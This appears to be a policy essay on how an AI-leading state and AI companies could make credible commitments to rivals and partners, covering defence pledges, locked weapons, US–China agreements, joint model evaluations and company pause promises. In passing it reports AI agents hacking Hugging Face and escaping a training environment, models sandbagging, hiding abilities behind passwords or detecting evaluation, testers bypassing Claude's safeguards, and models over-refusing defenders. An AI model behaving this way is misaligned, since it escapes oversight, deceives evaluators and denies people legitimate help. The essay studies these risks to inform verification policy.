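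A broad exception also weakens any penalty for breaking the pledge. In the earlier example, a leader that had tied its hands stood to gain 10 by exploiting its advantage and to lose 12 by breaking its word, so it held back. Suppose half of those who would have punished the leader forgive it because it was defending a partner. The penalty falls to 6, and breaking the promise becomes worthwhile. The leader can also wait for a suitable crisis. If each partner has a 1 per cent chance each year of a clash that would serve as an excuse, and the clashes are independent, a leader with two partners has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one excuse within ten years. With ten partners, the chance is about 63 per cent.

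The wording of the pledge can reduce this problem. The table shows whether each of three versions would let the leader use AI-derived weapons against the rival.

| Wording of the exception | Rival invades a partner | Leader says an invasion is imminent | Partner attacks first and the rival hits back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the leader responds only to attacks on itself | No | No | No |
| Broad: the leader may act "in defence of its partners" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
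| Narrow: the leader may respond once an armed attack on a partner has begun, if the partner did not start the fighting | Yes | No | No |

International law already has something close to the narrow version. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the right of individual and collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and requires states to report any action they take under it to the Security Council. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice ruled that the state under attack must itself say so and ask for help. A pledge could borrow that rule. A rival could easily observe a public request from the partner, and requiring one would stop the leader from inventing a victim. However, a partner that depended on the leader for chips and models might find it hard to refuse to make the request.

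A drawback of the narrow version is that the partner has to suffer the first attack. The leader could lessen this drawback by stating that the pledge does not restrict measures that stay on the partner's side of the border, such as shooting down incoming missiles or repairing networks. The leader could then take these measures at any time, without first proving who started the war.

Excluding partners that attack first would reassure the rival and lower the leader's risk of entrapment. But a partner surrounded by stronger neighbours may think it has to strike first to survive, as Israel has argued, and would see the exclusion as abandonment. A rival could also try to provoke a partner into attacking first.

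Cyberattacks make it harder to say when an armed attack has begun. If a partner's power grid fails, investigators may need weeks to establish who was responsible, and a leader that waited would be of little help. A sensible pledge would define an armed attack by its damage, such as deaths or destruction comparable to a bombing, and would allow the leader to help restore power immediately while it gathered evidence to justify further action. A partner facing months of theft and minor sabotage would still get no AI-enabled response against the attacker.

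Taiwan is the hardest case. Article 51 protects UN members, which Taiwan is not, and Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory. China would never accept a pledge that listed Taiwan among the states America may defend, but if the list left Taiwan out, Taipei would assume that America would not defend it. Washington might instead describe the forbidden act, for instance by reserving the right to respond to any large-scale use of force across a sea boundary. Beijing would understand that this covered Taiwan, but it would not have to sign a statement about Taiwan's status.

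### Weapons that can fire only in defence

A pledge can be reinterpreted in a crisis, so a leader might try to build the restriction into the weapon. In 1987 the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed active shields, weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. Patell and Guest revive the idea. An active shield would sense its surroundings and stay locked unless it detected an agreed condition, such as an attack on its owner. As evidence that locking a weapon is feasible, Patell and Guest cite permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. However, those locks restrain individual soldiers, while an active shield would have to restrain the government that owned it.

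They set three requirements:

1. The rival must be confident that the weapon really is an active shield, that its owner cannot remove the lock, and that the owner is not building replacements without one.
2. Active shields must make up a large enough part of the leader's arsenal, because otherwise the leader could simply attack with everything else.
3. Neither the leader nor the rival should be able to fool the shield about whether an attack has taken place.

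The second requirement depends on how many weapons remain unlocked, which a percentage can hide. Suppose a rival has 300 missile launchers and feels safe as long as 50 would survive, and each of the leader's strike weapons destroys one launcher. A leader with 1,000 strike weapons that locked 70 per cent of them would still have 300 free, enough to destroy every launcher. The rival would be safer facing a leader with 400 that locked only half, because the 200 left free could destroy only 200 launchers, leaving the rival with 100.

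Even an interceptor that can fire only at incoming missiles, and so seems a perfect active shield, could help the leader attack, because it would work just as well against missiles that a rival launched in retaliation. If the leader destroyed most of the rival's launchers with unlocked weapons, its interceptors might stop the few missiles that survived. This is one reason a rival may not find America's planned Golden Dome missile defence reassuring, even if its purpose is defensive. A pledge to build active shields would therefore have to cover the leader's strike weapons before its interceptors.

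The third requirement is the hardest to meet. A leader planning a first strike would want the shield to register a false attack on itself. A rival planning an attack would want the shield to fail to detect it, so that the leader's defences stayed locked. Patell and Guest add that each side has an incentive to propose a condition that it secretly knows how to fake, which would complicate the negotiations.

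They think geographic limits would be easier to agree on and harder to defeat with false information. Their example is a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, with a program that disables it if it enters a rival's airspace. The program would need only the missile's location, whereas a ban on first strikes would require it to determine who attacked whom from evidence that either side may have faked. Someone could still send the missile false satellite signals, but the program could check them against the missile's own record of the distance and direction it had travelled. The two governments could also agree on a line on a map more easily than on a definition of aggression.

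Geographic limits suit partners in one respect, because an interceptor that could never leave Japanese airspace could defend Japan on the first day of a war, before anyone had decided who started it. But it could not hit launchers inside China, which Japan might also want to do. Drawing a line in the Taiwan Strait would raise the same sovereignty dispute as listing partners. Geographic limits also do not work for cyber weapons, since malicious code can reach a power station in Shanghai through a rented server in Ohio.

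A lock on the leader's strike weapons would also restrict the leader when a partner needed help. If the shield detected only attacks on the United States, America could not use it to defend Japan. If it also detected attacks on Japan, it would need sensors on Japanese territory that China trusted, which would give China another place to look for ways to fool it. A leader might do better to lock the weapons best suited to a surprise attack on the rival's nuclear forces and leave the shorter-range ones it would use against an invasion fleet unlocked. Patell and Guest note that a shield need not be perfect. It can still be useful if it makes a first strike likely to fail while leaving a defensive one likely to succeed.

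### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

So far the United States and China have agreed only on the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024. The White House put the agreement in writing, and *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) calls it the first of its kind between the two countries.

The understanding of November 2026 is broader and much less certain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met. AsiaOne quotes him saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase covers a drone choosing where to fly, while the second might not cover a small air strike. Bessent attributed both statements to the two presidents,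 but elsewhere in his remarks he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

No written statement from either government mentions the military part. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. It attributes this to Xi alone and doesn't mention military decisions. According to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Xi's words closely match what China published after the September summit. Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *US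 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Bessent may therefore have reported a real but unwritten agreement, or given a general Chinese phrase a military meaning that Beijing never accepted. China has little reason to correct him in public, since his version does it no harm. Either way, each government could later deny having promised anything specific. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives them an early chance to write the understanding down.

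Even a written version would need to define involvement. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that the Maven targeting system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran. One officer approving 1,000 strikes in that time would have had at most 86 seconds for each. Twenty officers sharing the work without a break would have had almost 29 minutes for each. Both arrangements involve a human, but only the second leaves time to check whether a building is a school. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern at a Washington hearing in September.

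The understanding addresses one fear that both governments share, that software will start or escalate a war neither wants. Lonergan argues that the wider American–Chinese dialogue on AI is best seen as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. Such steps have no enforcement or verification, and they don't change the balance of AI power. If American orders require an officer to approve every major attack, a Chinese planner has slightly less reason to fear a malfunction, but no less reason to fear that a future president will deliberately use a decisive AI lead.

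Partners neither gain nor lose much from requiring human approval for military decisions. An accidental war in the Taiwan Strait would endanger Japan and Taiwan as much as anyone, so they benefit if human approval makes one less likely. They would have reason to object if "any military decisions" included missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to respond and already relies on automatic systems. The narrower wording, "major military actions", would probably exclude those systems, but a partner that hosts American interceptors should want the text to exclude them explicitly.

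## Testing models jointly with partners and with rivals

Outsiders can hardly observe how a leader's officers make decisions, but they could test its AI models if it let them. In a joint evaluation, two or more parties agree on rules and test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. The United States already does this with its partners, but it has so far announced only a plan to exchange testing methods with China.

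### Five decisions before the first test

Suppose a leader promises that none of its models will be able to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The parties first have to turn this into tasks and a limit. They might build 100 practice networks and agree that a model fails if it breaks into more than 20.

A partner would also want to test whether the model's safeguards let the partner's own defenders do their work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his team fight off the attack, so the team used an open Chinese model.

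A rival has little interest in safeguards, because the leader's government might use a version without them. Beijing would have learned very little about Mythos 5 from a test of Fable 5 with its filters on, even though both used the same underlying model.

The second decision is how much access the testers get. If they can only send requests over the internet, they see what a customer sees. They learn more if the developer switches off the safeguards, and more still if they can retrain the model, but each step also makes the model's secrets easier to learn. Testers also need proof that they are testing the right model. One form of proof is a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. Testers would have to compute it themselves on the machines that run the model, since a developer could otherwise show them the fingerprint of one model and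 the answers of another.

The parties then choose who runs the tests. Beijing would suspect an American laboratory of preparing the model to pass, while Washington would suspect that a Chinese laboratory was stealing it. They could use a neutral site, or let each side run its own tests in a sealed facility while the other watched.

The last two decisions, about who sees the results and what follows from a failure, are easier to make before anyone knows the score. If the model breaks into 15 of the 100 networks, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 7 points either way, so its true success rate could be 22 per cent. A partner waiting for the model might call this result a pass, while a rival would want the whole range below 20 per cent. With 400 networks, the margin would shrink to about 3.5 points.

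A failed test could leave a partner without a model it depends on, so the partner would want to keep the previous model in the meantime. The rival would want the leader's own agencies, not just its customers, to stop using the failed model.

| Decision | Partner needs to know | Rival needs to know | Secret from the partner | Secret from the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to test | Whether the tests cover the attacks it expects and the defensive work it needs | Whether they cover attacks on its own networks and forces | Weaknesses in the leader's networks | Weaknesses in the leader's and partners' networks |
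| Who gets access | Whether this is the model it will receive | Whether this is the strongest version the leader's government can use | Weights, unless it has custody of them | Weights and training methods |
| Who runs the tests | Whether its own experts can repeat them | Whether the leader could coach or swap the model | Other customers' data | The security of the test site |
| Who sees the results | Scores, flaws and repairs | Whether the model stayed within the limit | Flaws in other partners' systems | Detailed scores and working attacks |
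| What follows a failure | How long it will be without the model | Whether the leader has stopped using the model too | Very little | How to exploit the flaw before it is repaired |

### Tests among partners and between companies

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

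For their first joint exercise, the members tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had already published. They checked its general knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it invented facts when summarising text. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the members used two of their own testing tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Small differences in test setup could change the score, even among friendly institutes testing the same model.

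The second exercise tested two open-weight models in ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and kind of harm, and people still had to check the AI models that graded the answers. In a third exercise, in 2025, the members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, focusing on how to test agents rather than on how well any particular model did. The exercises have therefore given partners a common testing method more than an assessment of the models they depend on.

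In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests and shared its findings with the other and with the developer. In the American institute's comparison, o1 solved 45 per cent of one set of cyber challenges, while the next best model solved 35 per cent, and the difference came from cryptography problems. Testers also got round Claude's built-in safeguards in most attempts. Both institutes called their findings preliminary because they had only a short time with each model.

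Joint testing helps a partner judge whether a model is safe, but it doesn't guarantee continued access to the model, as Britain found when it lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own tests through the other's standard developer interface, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of how often models invent facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but judged that o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall.

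The two competitors tested each other's models without handing over weights or agreeing on a single set of tests, which is encouraging for governments that trust each other even less. But customers could already use those models, so neither company revealed much. A rival government would be asking about models that nobody outside the developer has seen.

### Where rivals could cooperate at acceptable risk

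Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research geopolitical rivals could do together without harming their own security. They assess four areas of research for four risks: cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Dangerous capabilities everywhere | Help for the rival in particular | Exposure of other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
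|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if the parties check only facts both already know | Possible, such as chip designs or data-centre security | A hidden backdoor could let a cheat appear compliant |
| Shared protocols, such as a definition of an AI incident | Very little | Very little | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | No access to models, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
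| Shared infrastructure, such as software or a computing cluster | Possible, since most tools have many uses | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly, though developers may aim for high scores | Possible through methods that draw out a model's full ability | High for topics such as cyberattack, low for topics such as bias | Joint tests may give access to models and test systems |

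Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are easier areas for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. They don't rank the areas within each pair or advise against trying the harder two. They also leave out the benefits of cooperation, which matter a good deal to anyone drafting a commitment. A shared definition of an incident is safe to negotiate partly because it reveals nothing about the leader's models, but for the same reason it gives a worried rival very little evidence. Evaluations carry more risk because they produce the information the rival wants.

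The paper's Cold War example suggests a way to start. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear explosions to find out whether their methods could verify a limit on the size of such tests. Both governments ratified the treaty containing that limit in 1990. The United States and China could likewise begin by testing a model that both can download and seeing whether they get the same score. They would find out whether they could agree on a measurement before anything depended on it, though neither would learn anything new about the other's best models.

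Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. In Bucknall and colleagues' scheme, this exchange counts mostly as work on protocols, but it would become riskier if it included ways to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities.

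### Known models and hidden ones

A rival has to check both that the models it knows about are within the agreed limits and that the leader has no others. Joint evaluation addresses only the first claim.

| Method | Claim it addresses | What it could establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests of a fingerprinted model | Known models | What the model could do in the tests | Partners test together; American and Chinese institutes have not begun |
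| Audits whose results outsiders can verify | Known models | That the developer reported a score honestly | Research stage |
| Mathematical proof that a model meets a specification | Known models | That it cannot do certain things | Far from ready for language models |
| Records of computing from chips or network equipment | Both, for the machines covered | That no recorded training run exceeded a limit | Early designs, including hardware-enabled guarantees |
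| Chip counts and site visits | Hidden models | That the leader has declared its chips | Possible now, but they do not show what the chips compute |
| Satellite images, power records and spying | Hidden models | That a large undeclared site exists | Governments use them now, but may miss small or rented sites |

Nuclear inspectors can tell from a sample of uranium whether a state has enriched it beyond what a power station needs. Computations leave no such trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. An inspector cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it has trained a weather model or a weapon. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could in principle show that a model meets an agreed standard without revealing anything else about it, but in 2025 they still needed too much computing power for wide use on AI.

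Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how often to visit because they can estimate a state's breakout time, which is how long it would need to make enough material for one bomb. A similar estimate is harder to make for AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader has a million chips and inspectors can account for 98 per cent of them, leaving 20,000 unaccounted for. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips 100 days to train, those 20,000 would need 500 days, so a yearly inspection would seem frequent enough. But if better software cut the computing needed to a fifth, they would need only 100 days, and the leader could finish between visits. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse warn that nobody has a mature way to predict such improvements.

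More testing of known models does little to reassure a rival that suspects there are hidden ones. If a rival is 95 per cent sure that the known models are within limits, and 60 per cent sure that there are no others, it is about 57 per cent sure of both, assuming the two doubts are independent. Better tests that raised the first figure to 99 per cent would raise the combined figure to only 59 per cent, while better chip accounting that raised the second to 80 per cent would raise the combined figure to 76 per cent.

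Partners have less need than rivals to check for hidden models. They mainly want to know whether the model they receive is safe and will stay available. They might have mixed feelings about a secret, stronger model, which could protect them as well as threaten their rival.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have started with warnings about AI incidents rather than joint tests. When Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, he proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to be more open with each other, according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export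 controls, though loosening them was one of Xi's main aims.

On 24 September President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). The next day the White House announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

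Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. By 17 November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

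Anthropic has reported four cases in the summer of 2026 in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). If one of those systems had belonged to a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese investigators would have traced the intrusion to an American company and might have taken it for an attack. Promptly telling them which machines were affected would have helped them close the security gap and given them a reason to wait before retaliating.

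A rival warned that a runaway AI test had breached its network would still have to decide whether to believe the alert, because a government caught breaking in could give the same explanation. An alert would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim noticed anything and included records that the victim could compare with its own. Silence is even harder to interpret, since it could mean that nothing has happened, that the developer has not noticed, or that the government has chosen not to report it. An alert channel can therefore reduce the danger from accidents, but it can't show that a leader in AI is keeping its promises. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report a similar view among experts, who see room to cooperate on shared cybersecurity weaknesses and crisis management despite deep mistrust.

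Partners have a stake in the channel too. If a model escaped its test in California, it might reach a bank in Tokyo as easily as a hospital in Shanghai. Japan would reasonably expect to hear about it at least as early as China does. Turkey's anger over the Jupiter missiles suggests how Japan might react if it learned of the incident from China.

### Amodei's proposal to the Security Council

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a sequence of steps to the Security Council on 23 September. Governments would start with narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to assess frontier models' capabilities and verify each other's commitments. A global alert system would follow. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's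 Sam Altman also asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and for fast incident reporting. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a shared definition of an incident.

A small agreement is an easy way for governments to practise, but biological weapons may be a poor subject for practising verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the weapons since 1975, but it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme while belonging to it. Tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen are also among the most sensitive, because the questions and correct answers could help someone make one. Governments could easily sign a ban in this area and then find it unusually hard to check together. They might do better to let each state test its own models under a shared protocol, and to try joint testing on a less dangerous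 subject.

The great powers' statements at the same session suggest that the second step would be the hardest. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report that France wanted common rules and safeguards within the UN. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, argued that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, which would leave little room for foreign inspectors. China called for solidarity and for equal weight on development and security, which commits it to very little.

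Pakistan voiced a fear of countries that depend on others for AI when it warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan belongs to the AI organisation that China launched in July, and it was partly complaining about American chip controls. But close partners of the United States could share the worry, because a leader that decides what counts as a failed test can use a failure to justify cutting off supply. One answer is to tie verification to access. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest that states which agree not to develop frontier models could receive subsidised use of the best ones in return. A partner that accepted would give up its own programme, so it would need a much firmer supply guarantee than any Washington has offered so far.

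### What could go wrong with joint tests

**Tests can leak capabilities.** Testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and anyone can reuse what they find. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its results on many tasks. Some developers later built this technique into their products. A good test of dangerous ability also gives a rival a score to aim for when building its own model.

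The usual safeguard is to reveal only whether the model passed. This helps, but a rival can still work out the score from repeated answers. If the score is a whole number from 0 to 100 and the rival can choose a new limit for passing each time, it can find the exact score with seven yes-or-no questions, because seven answers can distinguish 128 possibilities. The parties should therefore fix the limit in advance and restrict how often anyone can change it. Another safeguard is to run the rival's tests inside a sealed computer that releases only the agreed result, which hides the model from the rival and the questions from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such a system can keep test data private.

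**A model may behave differently when it is being tested.** Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at this. A developer could also train a model to hide an ability until it receives a password, and a leader trying to pass a rival's test would have an obvious motive to do this.

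In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team train models to underperform on purpose and another team try to identify them. The second team could not reliably distinguish these models from honest ones. Further training worked better, since a single correct demonstration of a task was enough to bring out a model's full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterward doesn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. This hardly matters for a promise about capabilities, which should be judged by the higher score in either case.

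This remedy makes the problem of leaks worse. Testers have to retrain the model, which is about the deepest access a developer can give. Washington might give British testers that access but would be very reluctant to give it to Chinese ones. A sealed facility could reduce the risk, though someone would have to persuade both governments that it was sealed.

**Partners may resent a rival learning as much as they do.** A Japanese grid operator would be alarmed if Beijing received a full report on the weaknesses of a model that helped run the operator's power stations. Partners might also ask what they had gained by aligning with Washington if China got the same information without doing so.

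Tiered disclosure is the natural reply. Everyone learns the rules and the result, while more sensitive findings go only to those who need them.

| Information | Public | Partner | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test rules, limit and consequences of failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass or fail, with the model's fingerprint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed scores | No | Yes | No, but it may ask for a retest |
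| Unrepaired flaws | No | Those that affect its own systems | No, unless they put it in immediate danger |
| Attack methods and ways to draw out full ability | No | Only its testing institute, where needed | No |
| A model that has reached outside systems | Once it is safe to publish | At once | At once, if its systems may be affected |

A rival may suspect that the partner's private report contains a different verdict. The leader can reduce that suspicion by publishing the table before testing starts, so that the rival knows what kinds of information it will not see. It can also let the rival demand a retest at a neutral site. Partners can leak the detailed scores, and the rival is likely to get them sooner if more partners have them. The leader should therefore write even the partner's version on the assumption that Beijing will eventually read it.

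## Commitments between AI companies

A leading AI company also has to reassure rival laboratories and assure its partners, who count on it to keep their defences current. A laboratory that fears losing its place may train its next model faster and test it less, though it won't start a preventive war. To reassure such a laboratory, a competitor has to convince it that slowing down won't leave it behind.

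Partners have more mixed feelings about slowness. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, uses OpenAI president Greg Brockman's phrase "defenders window" for the limited time in which the best models can help defenders before strong offensive abilities become widespread. As an invented example, suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a careless one, and its customers need four months with a new model to repair the flaws such a model could exploit. If the careful company releases the model and then pauses work on the next one, its customers finish two months before the careless company catches up. If it instead holds the finished model back for three months, they finish a month after the careless company catches up.

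A pause on training is therefore easier on partners than a pause on release, at least at first. If the training pause lasts much longer than the company's lead, customers who want the strongest model will have to buy it from a less careful company.

### Pausing alone

Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, promised that the company would "slow or stop" work on systems "we cannot sufficiently safeguard". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after its agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, at "a real competitive cost". Altman told the UN Security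 Council that month that OpenAI would slow down again if necessary, Roytburg reports.

OpenAI can't recover the time it lost in a pause, so the pause shows competitors that it was willing to give something up in September, but doesn't make racing less tempting in March. Competitors also had to take most of this on trust, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether or not a training run has stopped.

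Employees are more likely to notice if their company breaks a pause. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a letter asking Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A company with many such employees would struggle to keep a broken pause secret, although signing a letter is much less risky than exposing one's employer.

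### Why Anthropic made its pause conditional

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, contained a stricter promise. If the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up, whatever its competitors did.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was less clear-cut than it had hoped, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security alone. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading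 the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Under the revision, competitors can no longer expect Anthropic to stop when its safeguards fall short, but customers can expect it not to fall behind by choice. The remaining promise is also hard to enforce, because Anthropic judges whether both conditions are met. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. An outsider could reasonably think that both conditions had been met, but Anthropic could just as reasonably reply that its current models did not yet pose that risk.

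In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow down but still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI has kept similar flexibility in its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy that Lehane invokes. The April 2025 version let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

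Conditional promises can work if companies really would prefer that everyone slowed down. Suppose a company values a pause by all at 3, racing while the others pause at 2 (because racing might cause a disaster that hurts it too), a race by all at 1, and pausing while others race at 0. If *q* is the chance that the others keep to the pause, pausing is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Pausing is better when

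3*q* > 1 + *q*, which is the same as *q* > 1/2.

If a company has three competitors, each 80 per cent likely to hold back, and they decide independently, the chance that all three hold back is about 51 per cent. A fourth competitor lowers the chance that all hold back to 41 per cent, and the company races. If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, racing is better whatever the others do, so the company races even if it is certain that they will hold back.

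Better information about competitors can raise *q*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators "employee-like access", as banks sometimes do with government supervisors, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to provide this access without waiting for others and had begun by November. If evaluators raised confidence in each of four competitors to 90 per cent, the chance that all would hold back would be about 66 per cent. But Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI from evaluators working inside Anthropic, so the company that moves first mostly reassures others.

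### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety.

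This promise is attractive to a competitor in the lead, which would have less reason to cut corners if it knew that the trailing company would eventually help it instead of trying to overtake it. The help could also include staff and computing power that a pause would otherwise leave idle.

Customers might like it less. OpenAI's customers would want to know who would maintain the models they already used, and everyone would lose an alternative supplier just as one company was becoming extremely powerful.

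OpenAI also reserved the right to decide whether a competitor was value-aligned and how close that competitor was to AGI. Even if Anthropic is ahead, as Karpf thinks, OpenAI could deny that either condition holds, so a breach would be almost impossible to prove. In April 2026, Altman wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI expected to need to collaborate at times with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but he did not repeat the promise to stop competing.

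### The proposal for a shared limit

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control, and called on every leading laboratory to make the same commitment.

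A shared limit addresses the main weakness of a unilateral pause, because a careful company doesn't fall behind if everyone stops at the same point. Its partners might go without upgrades for a while, but no competitor inside the agreement would overtake their supplier by being less careful. Developers outside the agreement, including those in China, still could.

Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, but Constantin notes that they did not say where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a limit that moves only after a company demonstrates better safeguards could hold the company back for years. The criticism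 is fairer if the company judges its own demonstration.

### Measuring a model by perplexity

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, following *Perplexity and Intelligence* by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

A model reads text in fragments, each usually a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Suppose a test text has two fragments, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8.

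1. Multiply the probabilities: 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16.
2. Take the square root, because there are two fragments: 1/4. This is the model's typical probability for a correct fragment.
3. Divide 1 by the result: 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4. The perplexity is 4, so the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely fragments.

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Here the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. A better model that gave both fragments a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69. Because a lower loss means a better model, a capability limit would set a minimum loss.

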